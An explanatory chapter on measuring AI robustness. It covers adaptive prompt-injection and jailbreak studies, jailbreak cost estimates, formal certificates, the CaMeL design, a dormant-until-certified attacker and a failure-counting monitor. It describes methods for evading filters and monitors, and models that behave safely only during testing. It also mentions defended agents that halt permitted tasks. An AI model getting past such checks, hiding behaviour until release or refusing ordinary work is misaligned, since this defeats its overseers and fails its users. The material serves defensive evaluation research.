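Suppose one office agent forwards the company's salary list whenever an email contains a certain odd sentence, which appears in one ordinary email in a million. Another agent forwards the list at random, once in a million emails. Both fail on average once in a million ordinary emails. An attacker who finds the sentence can get the list from the first agent with a single email, but would need to send the second agent about 700,000 emails for an even chance of getting it.

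### What a threat model states

The set $A$ is much larger for an intelligence service than for a bored teenager. A robustness figure therefore needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and budget. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, spell theirs out for a defence they designed for AI agents:

| Part | A possible attack on the office agent | Dhouib and colleagues' test |
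|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get the salary list sent to an outside address | Cause an unintended tool call, a disclosure or a harmful action |
| Access | Can email one employee, but can't see what the agent does | Can insert text into what a tool returns, but can't change the user's request, the standing instructions or the model |
| Knowledge | Knows which product the company uses | Chooses the text without regard to the model under test |
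| Budget | 100 emails in a month | Fixed texts, with no revision after a failure |

Studies vary a good deal in how much access they give the attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who can inspect the whole model, attackers who see the probabilities behind each answer, and attackers who see only the answer. Someone who attacks another company's agent by email may not see its answer at all.

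Attackers also succeed more often when they know how a defence works. MELON, one of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested, runs the agent a second time on a different request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. An automated attacker that knew nothing about MELON got past it in 76 per cent of scenarios, and one that knew how it worked succeeded in 95 per cent. Security engineers have long assumed that attackers know the design, a principle that Nasr and colleagues trace to 1883.

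In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the system do something its developer forbids, such as help with a weapon. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the system reads while working for an honest user, as in the email with hidden instructions for the office agent. A jailbreaker sees every answer and can try again at once, while someone who plants instructions usually sees much less but can exploit the victim's permissions. A model's resistance to one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence about its resistance to the other.

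### Twelve defences and a fixed list of attacks

A static test uses inputs chosen beforehand without regard to the system, while an adaptive attack changes in response to what the system does. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published adaptive attacks on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

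The gap is clearest where the team ran both kinds of test on the same model. AgentDojo is a public set of simulated tasks, such as handling email and booking travel, in which the material the agent reads contains planted instructions. The team compared AgentDojo's fixed attack with an automated search that made up to 800 attempts per scenario and learned from each response. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the attack succeeded:

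| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting (marks off untrusted text) | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |

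The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence in place. A developer who relied on it for testing would have found nothing to fix, although an adaptive attacker could succeed in three out of four scenarios.

The table also shows exceptions to the headline figure. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded against PIGuard 71 per cent of the time, but PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 74 per cent to 39 per cent. GPT-5 Mini resisted the search better than Gemini with every defence listed. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well, but they didn't test this.

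The search left out agents that commit to a plan before reading any outside material. Planted text can't change such a plan, so in most of these scenarios the attack was bound to fail. This resistance comes from the agent's design, which makes it closer to a guarantee than to a test result, but the design also limits the agent to tasks it can plan in advance.

As a group, people were better attackers than the search. More than 500 took part in an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent of them. But this compares a crowd with a single run of a program. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search.

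The competition also shows why the share of attempts that succeed is a poor measure of robustness. In one challenge, 9.3 per cent of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8 per cent with it. The filter is unlikely to have helped attackers. The prizes rewarded shorter versions of attacks that already worked, so the difference may reflect how often people resubmitted successful attacks.

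### One test, four attackers

By autumn 2026, fixed attacks rarely worked against the best models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that fewer than 1 per cent of the attacks collected in the Gray Swan Arena, a public competition, succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. This was a static test, because it replayed attacks that people had written against other models. In November 2026 the team, from Google DeepMind, published an adaptive test.

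The test has 100 scenarios. In each, an agent carries out a task for a user, and the attacker plants text in the result of the last tool the agent uses, trying to make the agent take one unrelated, harmless action. For example, while the agent is booking a tutoring session, the attacker tries to make it record blood-pressure readings. The attack succeeds only if the agent's next step is exactly that action, with nearly every detail right. The attacker is a group of 16 AI agents that share notes and can query the target 320 times in total. They start with approaches that the team had collected from runs against an older Gemini model.

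The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the target resisted every attempt. The first four columns of results count only the first 150 queries:

| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Argon, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 | 10 |
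| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 (open model) | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 |

If Google had stopped after the first three results for Argon, it could have used the rule of three to report truthfully, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model resists at least 97 per cent of such attacks. The same model resisted 87 per cent of attacks from a stronger attacker on the same scenarios. If the true rate had still been 97 per cent, a result that low would occur about once in 100,000 tests. The confidence interval accounted for chance in which scenarios were sampled, but not for a change of attacker. Testing more scenarios with the original attacks would have pushed the bound towards 100 per cent and made it more misleading.

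When Gemini 3.8 Flash could read Argon's reasoning, it got through in 8 of the 100 scenarios instead of none. The perfect scores are a little uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 99.1 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash against Argon. A single run of 100 scenarios can't produce that figure, so some results must come from other runs.

The team switched off Gemini's safety classifiers and every defence outside the model, so these figures are not the failure rates of Google's products. The team also deliberately chose harmless target actions, so that the test would measure only whether the model can tell its user's instructions from the attacker's. A model may refuse to send out a password because the action is dangerous, even if it has treated the attacker's text as its user's instructions. The figures therefore probably overstate the chance of an obviously harmful action. But steps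 that are harmless on their own can add up to an attack. Ransomware, for example, lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals.

In a smaller experiment with the defences on, Kurakin and colleagues used an attacker based on GLM-5.3, an open model, and broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 queries. In the main test, without the defences, attacks using the same model succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in about 89 per cent of scenarios. The two experiments had different tasks, goals and budgets, so comparing them can't show how much the defences contributed.

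A standard that names a model as the attacker would need a rule for when to replace it. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that a model's skill at attacking other models correlates with its skill at exploiting software weaknesses. On ExploitBench, which tests the second skill, Argon scored 87.4 per cent and the other four attackers in this comparison scored between 22.3 and 54.4. Five models are too few to establish the correlation, but a test laboratory might use such scores to judge when its attacker has become obsolete.

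### Counting attempts

One way to state the attacker's budget is to report success after $k$ attempts, meaning the share of scenarios in which at least one of the first $k$ attempts works. For Argon, the 87 per cent corresponds to a success rate of 13 per cent after 150 attempts, and the 66 per cent to a success rate of 34 per cent after 320.

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be enough to calculate the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts, just as the office agent's failure rate per task gave the chance of a lost file in a year. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, only 0.2 per cent of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching. A developer who quoted only that figure would be reporting the risk from an attacker who tries once. At the same rate, 500 independent submissions would have a 63 per cent chance of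 at least one success.

This calculation doesn't work for attackers who learn. If the chance of success per query were constant, an attacker with 13 successes against Argon by query 150 would have about 26 by query 320. The attacker had 34, so it was probably getting better as it went, though 13 successes is a small base for an extrapolation. Testers therefore have to count successes at 320 queries rather than estimate them from a shorter test.

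The right number of attempts to allow in a test, $k$, depends on whether anyone would notice the failed ones. An attacker who buys the same office agent can practise on it thousands of times in private and then send the victim one email. If the company's agent has unusual instructions that the attacker can't copy, the attacker has to practise by emailing the victim, who may call the IT department after a few strange emails.

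### Hours and dollars

The number of attempts is a poor measure of a human expert's effort, because an expert may think for an hour between two attempts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measures expert time instead. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. For one system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for questions about biological misuse. For another system, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and had to develop a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

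These results cover two systems in one of the best-defended subjects. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, often much more easily outside biology. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. AISI thinks the developer's effort on safeguards matters most. The Google study's results for Kimi K3, a capable model that resisted almost nothing, fit this view.

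A figure for how many hours an attack takes also goes out of date when someone builds a better tool. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The attack that took seven hours of expert work may now need only computing time.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measures the cost in dollars of finding a universal jailbreak. In July 2026 the researchers' organisation, FAR.AI, tested four leading models with 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques. The researchers counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75 per cent of requests in at least one of five dangerous subjects, such as explosives or hacking. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. When experts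 chose the combinations, 385 of 500 worked on Grok and 231 of 500 on Gemini.

Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the study gives only a lower bound on the cost of finding one for these models. If the 1,000 combinations tested were a fair sample, then by the rule of three, up to 3 in 1,000 combinations could still work. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 could be universal jailbreaks.

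The study also excluded attacks that adapt to the target, so Timm and colleagues present their test as a minimum. A model that fails lacks defences that other companies already use, but one that passes may still be insecure. Standards can sensibly use static tests this way, to fail systems with little effort, but should give little weight to a pass.

### Competitions and bounties

Public competitions bring in more kinds of attacker than a laboratory can hire. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition in which entrants found more than 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use. These exploits show that the safeguards had many holes, but not how hard the holes were to find, since that also depends on how many attempts failed.

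A competition can also give a rough estimate of what an attack costs. Nasr and colleagues offered $20,000 for 40 challenges, an average of $500 each, and entrants beat every one. Some entrants may have taken part for fun or reputation, so an attacker who had to pay people for their time might need to spend more.

In a bounty programme, a company offers money to anyone who gets past its safeguards. AISI mentions such programmes as a way to find and fix attacks that are spreading online. If a company offers $20,000 for a universal jailbreak and nobody claims it, the safeguards may have held, or the few people able to break them may have been busy or may have expected to earn more by selling the jailbreak elsewhere. To use an unclaimed bounty as evidence, the company would need to know how many skilled people tried and for how long.

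### When a failed attack is evidence

Dhouib and colleagues trained Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, to behave as though planted text weren't there. The success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks fell from 39.5 to 1.0 per cent. They then tried a published adaptive attack, which improves by learning from its successes. Against most combinations of model and defence, it never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from.

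They didn't count this in their defence's favour, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and they claim robustness only against static attacks. The caution seems right. Fixed attacks succeeded 1.1 per cent of the time against SecAlign++, a rival defence in their comparison, which is almost the same rate as against their own. Nasr and colleagues had already attacked a larger model from the same line of work, Meta SecAlign, and raised the attack success rate from 2 to 96 per cent.

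How much a failed attack tells us depends on how likely it was to find a weakness if one existed. The simplest check is to run the same attack, with the same budget, on a comparable system with known weaknesses. The three weaker attackers in the Google study pass this check, because they failed completely against Argon but beat Gemini 3.6 Flash in 83 to 89 per cent of scenarios. Their failure is therefore evidence that Argon resists attackers of that strength, though it is little evidence about stronger ones. By contrast, the only public adaptive attack that Kurakin and colleagues could reproduce broke 2 of 80 scenarios on the older Gemini 3.6 Flash with its defences on, so its failure against a new model would be very little evidence that the model is secure.

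It also matters whether an attack ended because it had stopped making progress or because it had used up its budget. Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 attempts, so another 100 would have added little. The attack on Argon was still gaining at query 320, so Argon's 66 per cent would probably drop with a larger budget. As the MELON case shows, a failed attack is also weaker evidence if the attacker knew nothing about the defence.

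Finally, a defence has to leave the agent able to do its work. Dhouib and colleagues found that the PromptGuard 2 filter cut attack success on Gemma from 39.5 to 16.1 per cent, but the share of user tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from 64.0 to 42.9 per cent. Their own defence raised that share to 80.5 per cent. They also saw models trained with earlier methods stop halfway through permitted tasks. One model that had to change a password asked the user for the verification code, although it could have looked it up with its tools.

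### The case for making attacks expensive

Nasr and colleagues tested whether defences hold regardless of the attacker's resources. By their standard, which almost nothing in current AI would meet, a defence isn't truly secure if an attacker can break it with a day of computing on a cluster of graphics processors.

AISI accepts that safeguards won't stop all misuse, but argues that strong ones on the most capable systems delay the point at which dangerous uses become cheap and widely available, giving governments and companies time to prepare. The Singapore Consensus reports that developers have greatly increased the effort needed to get past their safeguards, though experts still manage it. Other kinds of security also aim for delay. Buyers choose a safe, for example, by how long it would hold up a burglar with tools. Nasr and colleagues themselves allow that filters are useful against unskilled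 attackers.

Whether a higher cost deters anyone depends on how often an attack can be reused. If an attack costs $c$ to develop, works $m$ times before someone blocks it, and earns $g$ each time, it pays when

$$m\,g > c$$

If an expert's time costs $200 an hour, the 10-minute jailbreak costs about $33 and the seven-hour one $1,400. Suppose an attack on the office agent takes the same effort and earns $50 per victim. If it works on 1,000 companies before the developer blocks it, it earns $50,000 and is profitable despite the fortyfold increase in cost. If the developer blocks it after 20 victims, it earns only $1,000, so it is worth making at $33 but not at $1,400. Stopping this attacker therefore takes both the safeguard and the quick repair. The calculation only applies to attackers who want money; a terrorist group might be willing to spend $1,400 on one answer.

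With jailbreaks, the attacker can also choose the model. Timm and colleagues found that the cost of breaking leading models varied by more than a hundredfold, and they warn that someone refused by one model can try others. AISI adds that anyone can cheaply strip the safeguards from an open model. For knowledge that many models have, misuse is therefore only as hard as breaking the weakest of them, and one developer's extra effort may hardly change that. With prompt injection, by contrast, an attacker who wants a particular company's salary list has to get past that company's agent, so the company keeps the full benefit of making the agent harder to attack.

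## What can be proved about robustness

A failed attack doesn't rule out a stronger one, such as the one that got past Gemini 4 Argon in the test by Kurakin and colleagues. A proof of robustness covers every attack in a stated class $A$, including attacks nobody has thought of:

$$\text{for every } x \in A, \quad f(x) \text{ is acceptable}$$

Here $f(x)$ is what the system does with input $x$. A better attacker can't overturn such a proof without going outside $A$. The value of a certificate (a mathematical or statistical guarantee that a stated property holds within stated limits) therefore depends on how much $A$ covers and on what "acceptable" means.

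### Bounding a network's outputs

To formally verify a neural network, a program takes a range of inputs and calculates a range that must contain every output the network could produce from them. If everything in that range is acceptable, the proof is complete.

Suppose a tiny filter gives each email a score $y$ and holds the email for review if the score is above zero. It counts the links, $x_1$, and the attachments, $x_2$, and has two neurons:

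$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_2 - h_1$$

The company wants proof that the filter holds every email with 4 to 8 links and 2 to 4 attachments. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ is smallest at 4 − 4 and largest at 8 − 2, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 6. Similarly, $h_2$ lies between 5 and 11. The score is therefore at least 5 − 6 = −1, which is not enough for a proof.

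In fact no such email scores −1. The first neuron reaches 6 only if there are 8 links, and the second falls to 5 only if there are 4. Interval bounds ignore this connection, so they are too loose. The remedy is to split the range and bound each part:

| Links | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | 0 to 6 | 5 to 11 | −1 |
| 4 to 6 | 0 to 4 | 5 to 9 | 1 |
| 6 to 8 | 2 to 6 | 7 to 11 | 1 |

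Both halves stay above zero, which proves the property. The true minimum is 3, but the proof doesn't need it.

The best tools use tighter bounds, which keep track of how neurons depend on the same inputs, and split only where the bounds are still too loose. Each round of splitting can double the work. Some networks may always be slow to verify. One set of problems in the field's annual competition uses networks built from a hard kind of logic puzzle. A tool that verified every network quickly would also solve all puzzles of that kind quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

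The latest competition had 3,618 problems on 553 networks, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The networks varied a great deal in size:

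| Network | Parameters | Typical property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box of numbers around a sentence gets the same label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The turn advice is right over a range of flight situations |
| Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if every colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if one pixel, or up to all of them, changes slightly |

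Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three tools settled all 186 collision-avoidance problems, with a limit of about two minutes each. When researchers first posed these problems, some took days and some never finished. But the largest network in the competition was no larger than the year before, and the language model Qwen3-32B has more than 200 times as many parameters. The image transformers, which are the closest in structure to language models, have only two or three layers.

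Making a network robust also reduces its accuracy. One set of problems used image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. One of these networks labels 85.4 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN can certify 60.3 per cent of them against every change of up to 2/255 in each colour value. Another labels 57.7 per cent correctly, including 34.6 percentage points that the tool can certify against changes of up to 8/255. Even with 1,000 seconds per picture, the tool ran out of time on about 5 per cent of 60,000 cases.

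The proof tools themselves have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the main track gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a network may not behave as proved in borderline cases. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that another program can check. A standard that accepted proofs would need the same requirement, because otherwise an assessor would have to trust a tool that may be wrong.

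### Adding noise to the input

Randomised smoothing gives a weaker kind of guarantee but works with much larger networks, because it doesn't require analysing the network's internals. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) set out the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. To label a picture, the software makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label.

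Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the chance that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and $p_B$ the chance that it gets the runner-up. An attacker can't change the result without moving the picture by at least

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right]$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses it. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

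The formula works because a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. If the picture moves by a distance $\delta$, then in the worst case the two chances become

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \tfrac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \tfrac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

They are equal when $\delta = R$. With $\sigma$ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.99 and $p_B$ = 0.01, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is 2.33 and $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ is −2.33, so $R$ is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

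VGG-16 takes pictures with 150,528 colour values. If each runs from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a radius of 1.16 can change any single value completely, or all of them at once by 0.003. The second change is less than one of the 255 steps on the usual colour scale, and a person would not notice it.

The certificate is statistical because the software has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling. If 300 noisy copies all get the same label, then by the rule of three $p_A$ is at least 0.99 with 95 per cent confidence, which gives the radius of 1.16. Using ten thousand times as many copies, or three million, would only roughly double the radius, to about 2.38, even if they all got the same label.

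### From pixels to sentences

Two pictures with similar pixel values look alike to a person, but shared words are a poor guide to whether two sentences mean the same thing. "Delete the drafts and keep the contracts" and "Delete the contracts and keep the drafts" contain the same words but ask for opposite things, while "bin the old stuff" and "remove all outdated files" share no words and mean nearly the same. If an attacker rewrites a request completely, any count of changed words may therefore be high even though the meaning hasn't changed.

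Language models turn words into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and software can add noise to those numbers. But most points near an embedding don't correspond to any word, so a certificate for a small region around a word's embedding might be correct and still cover no other text.

The sentence classifier in the competition is an attempt to avoid this problem. It works on two collections of text, one about people asking whether they are talking to a robot and the other about medical questions. For a given sentence, the designers generated versions with typing errors, changed words and new phrasing, then drew the smallest box that contained all of their embeddings. A tool then had to prove that every point in the box gets the same label. Such a network could act as a filter for a larger system. The proof doesn't cover the much larger model that produces the embeddings, or rewordings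 whose embeddings fall outside the box. The embedding of a sentence with a different meaning could also fall inside the box, in which case the proof would guarantee a wrong label.

Another approach limits how the attacker may edit the text, rather than the distance between the original and edited versions. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) starts with a filter that recognises harmful requests, and considers an attacker who adds up to $d$ tokens at the end to evade it. The paper's method, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the whole request, then on the request without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to $d$. It blocks the request if the filter flags any version. One of these versions is the original request without the added tokens, so erase-and-check blocks the attack whenever the filter would have flagged the original.

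The proof holds whatever the added string contains. To cover 20 added tokens, the filter has to run 21 times. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless text in 100 and its mistakes were independent, 21 runs would block 19 per cent of harmless requests. Real mistakes overlap, so the figure should be lower. If the attacker may insert tokens anywhere, the number of versions to check grows rapidly. With up to three insertions in a request of 100 tokens, there are 166,751.

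The attack class leaves out rewording, translation, fictional framing, and requests split over several messages, all of which human attackers use. The certificate also depends on the filter recognising the plain request, which somebody has to test.

### Guarantees from the design of the system

The third kind of guarantee assumes the model may do anything and limits the consequences. If the office agent's account has no access to the salary list, the agent can't send it, whatever the attacker writes. Permissions this strict would make the agent useless for much of its work, so researchers have looked for finer-grained ones.

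CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates what the user asks from what the agent reads. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it as an example of the "Dual LLM" pattern, which uses two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a plan. The second extracts information from untrusted material, such as emails, but can't use tools. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the plan is a program in a restricted version of Python. As the software runs this program, it labels each piece of data with its origin and checks every tool call against the company's policies.

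Suppose an employee tells the office agent, "Send Friday's minutes to the address in Anna's email." The plan has three steps: find the email, extract the address, and send the minutes. Anna's email contains a hidden instruction to send the salary list to a stranger. The plan has no step that opens the salary list, and the model that reads the email can't add one, so this attack fails even if the hidden text fully controls that model's output.

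The attacker can still try to make the second model return the stranger's address instead of Anna's, so that the agent sends him the minutes. The labels are meant to prevent this by recording that the address came from an email. A policy can then require that the address already be in the company's address book or that the employee approve it. An ordinary sandbox can't treat addresses differently based on their source, because it either permits email or forbids it.

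CaMeL therefore guarantees that text the agent reads can't add steps to the plan, and that no tool call breaks a policy. This holds for any wording and any number of attempts, as long as the software that runs the plan has no bugs and the policies match what the company intended. *Operationalizing CaMeL* identifies a weakness in the first condition. For example, Python lets a program change course when an error occurs, which makes it hard to prove where information can flow. The paper suggests a simpler, purpose-built language whose loops can't run forever.

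The protection stops the agent from completing some tasks on its own. "Do whatever the client asks for in her last email" has no fixed plan, because the next step depends on untrusted text. If a tenth of the company's 200,000 daily tasks were like this, 20,000 a day would fail or need a person's approval, and people who approve that many requests soon stop reading them. The tasks in the AgentDojo test set suit the design better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that CaMeL was much more secure on these tasks than defences such as spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, at a "comparatively modest utility cost". A company would have to measure the loss of utility on its own tasks.

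Several failures remain possible. Hidden text can make the second model write a false summary, which an employee may then act on. The first model can misread an honest request and plan to delete the wrong folder. A dishonest employee can ask for something harmful, and the design treats the user's requests as trusted. If agents pass messages to each other, planted text can spread between them unless the labels are passed along with it.

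### No formal definition of harm

For the collision-avoidance networks, the property is an inequality between output numbers, which a computer can check. Nobody has such a formula for harmful text. An explanation of how ransomware finds and deletes backups helps an attacker, but it also helps an IT department protect its backups. Whether the explanation is harmful depends on who reads it and what they already know, and neither is in the text.

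CaMeL avoids the problem because its policies concern actions and the origins of data. A condition such as "the recipient is in the address book" is either true or false. For the same reason, the most useful proofs about an agent today cover what it can do with its tools and very little of what it writes.

Filtering would be hard even with a perfect definition of harm. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will ever carry out a certain action, such as deleting a file. A filter can reject every program it can't analyse, but it will then reject many harmless ones.

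*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are models for which no filter that uses much less computation than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. Companies want filters to use much less computation than the models they protect. An attacker can exploit this difference by locking a harmful request inside a puzzle that takes, say, a million steps to solve. The model can run for a million steps and read the request, but a filter limited to 100,000 steps can't find out what it says.

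The result proves that such models exist, but not that every model on sale is one. The model has to be able to solve the puzzle and must not refuse to. A company can also check what the agent does afterwards, and an agent that has solved the puzzle still needs permission to send the salary list.

### An attacker who waits for the certificate

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, preprint, October 2026) sets out a limit on testing. It considers an attacker who does nothing until a system has passed its assessment, much as some diesel cars kept their emissions down only during official tests.

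The argument assumes that, while the attacker is dormant, everything the tester can observe is exactly as likely as it would be with no attacker. It also assumes that the attacker can tell when the system has been certified and still has access to it, and that the certificate is permanent and nobody checks the system's later behaviour.

The proof is short. Before certification, the tester sees the same thing with or without the attacker, so any test passes both systems equally often. A test that passes at least a share $1-\gamma$ of unattacked systems must therefore pass at least that share of systems with a dormant attacker. If a task fails with probability $p$ without interference and $v$ under attack, the expected number of extra failures in the next $H$ tasks is at least

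$$H\,(v-p)\,(1-\gamma)$$

Suppose the attacker can reach 1,000 of the office agent's tasks and raises the failure rate on them from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. If the test passes 95 per cent of good agents, the company should expect at least 474 extra failures. This minimum is the same however long or sophisticated the test is. The tester can lower it by failing more good agents, and it reaches zero if the test fails every agent.

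A second bound counts failures within a fixed period of $n$ tasks that includes the assessment. If an unattacked system gets its certificate after $S_0$ tasks, the attacker can expect to cause

$$v\,E\big[\max(0,\; n-S_0)\big]$$

failures before the period ends. With 40 tasks and $v$ at 0.9, a tester who always certifies after task 10 leaves room for 27 failures, and one who always certifies after task 30 leaves room for 9, although both pass every good system. Waiting until task 40 brings this count to zero, but the attacker can then start on task 41.

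Singh also tried the strategy on simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo. After each of 48 assessments, all of which ended in a certificate, the agent faced the same four tasks with and without an attack. It broke a security rule in 96 of 192 attacked tasks and in none of the 191 unattacked tasks that gave a result. In another experiment, an AI attacker had to guess from unreliable hints whether the assessment was over. Its average estimate of the probability that it was over was 7 per cent during the assessment and 74 per cent afterwards. Useful hints raised violations from 1.41 to 2.07 per eight tasks, but this difference could be due to chance if the runs without a clear outcome are counted in the least favourable way. Singh hasn't released the code or the records, so others can check the proof but not yet the experiments.

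If a tester sees only a system's behaviour, a pass applies only to the period of the test. To extend it to later use, the tester would need to argue that no dormant attacker has access, or change one of the theorem's assumptions. The same would be true of a model that imitated a safe model perfectly until release and then misbehaved. Real imitations may be imperfect, however, and a tester who can read the model's internals has more information than the theorem assumes.

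The easiest assumption to change is the permanent certificate. Singh describes a monitor that keeps counting failures and shuts the system down for good once they become too frequent to be chance. For a reference failure rate $p_0$ and a chance of at most $\alpha$ of stopping a good system, the number of failures above $p_0H$ can never exceed

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}H\left(\ln\tfrac{H}{\alpha}+\tfrac{1-p_0}{4p_0}\right)}+1$$

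even if the attacker knows how the monitor works. With $p_0$ at 1 in 10 and $\alpha$ at 0.05, this allows about 270 extra failures in 10,000 tasks and about 3,090 in a million, so a hundred times the work brings only eleven times the damage. For rare failures the guarantee is poor. With $p_0$ at 1 in 1,000, it allows about 1,150 extra failures in 10,000 tasks, where a good system would have 10. Most attacks should trigger the alarm much sooner than the bound requires.

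In live tests, the monitor cut violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 tasks and never stopped an unattacked system. It stopped the attacked agents after about 12 tasks on average, so much of the reduction came from their doing fewer tasks. Among tasks carried out, the violation rate fell from 50 to about 31 per cent. Like any monitor, it does not prevent failures that happen before the alarm.

### Should proof be the aim?

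Some researchers conclude that safety-critical AI should come with proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system with three parts: a mathematical model of the world in which the AI acts, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification.

The best argument for proving robustness is that no test of reasonable length can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion or rule out an attacker who waits. A proof can do both, within its assumptions. Finding a proof is hard, but checking one is much easier, so a developer could let an untrusted AI search for the proof and then check it with a small, simple program. AI is already making verification tools easier to build. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 verification competition, was written in two months with an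 AI coding assistant. It settled 3,108 of the main track's problems, 56 fewer than the winner.

Critics reply that the hard part is writing the specification. Vibecheck still requires someone to write down the property, and a faster verifier doesn't help if nobody can. Suppose a developer proves that the office agent never deletes a file marked "signed". An employee scans a signed contract and forgets to mark it, and the agent deletes it without violating the property. The proof was correct, but its model of the office didn't include employees who forget to mark files. A model that covered everyone who might misuse a chemistry answer would be far harder to build, and nobody could prove that it was complete.

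The reply is convincing for harmful text but less so for actions, where drafters can often choose a different property to prove. "The agent deletes only what the user wanted deleted" can't be proved, because it depends on the user's intentions. Drafters could instead require that "every file the agent deletes stays recoverable for 30 days", which needs only a file store that moves deleted files to a place where the agent has no permissions. An assessor could verify this by reading a few hundred lines of code and the access settings, without testing the model. This approach doesn't work for email, because the company can't recall a message once it has been sent to someone outside.

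## How evidence becomes a pass mark

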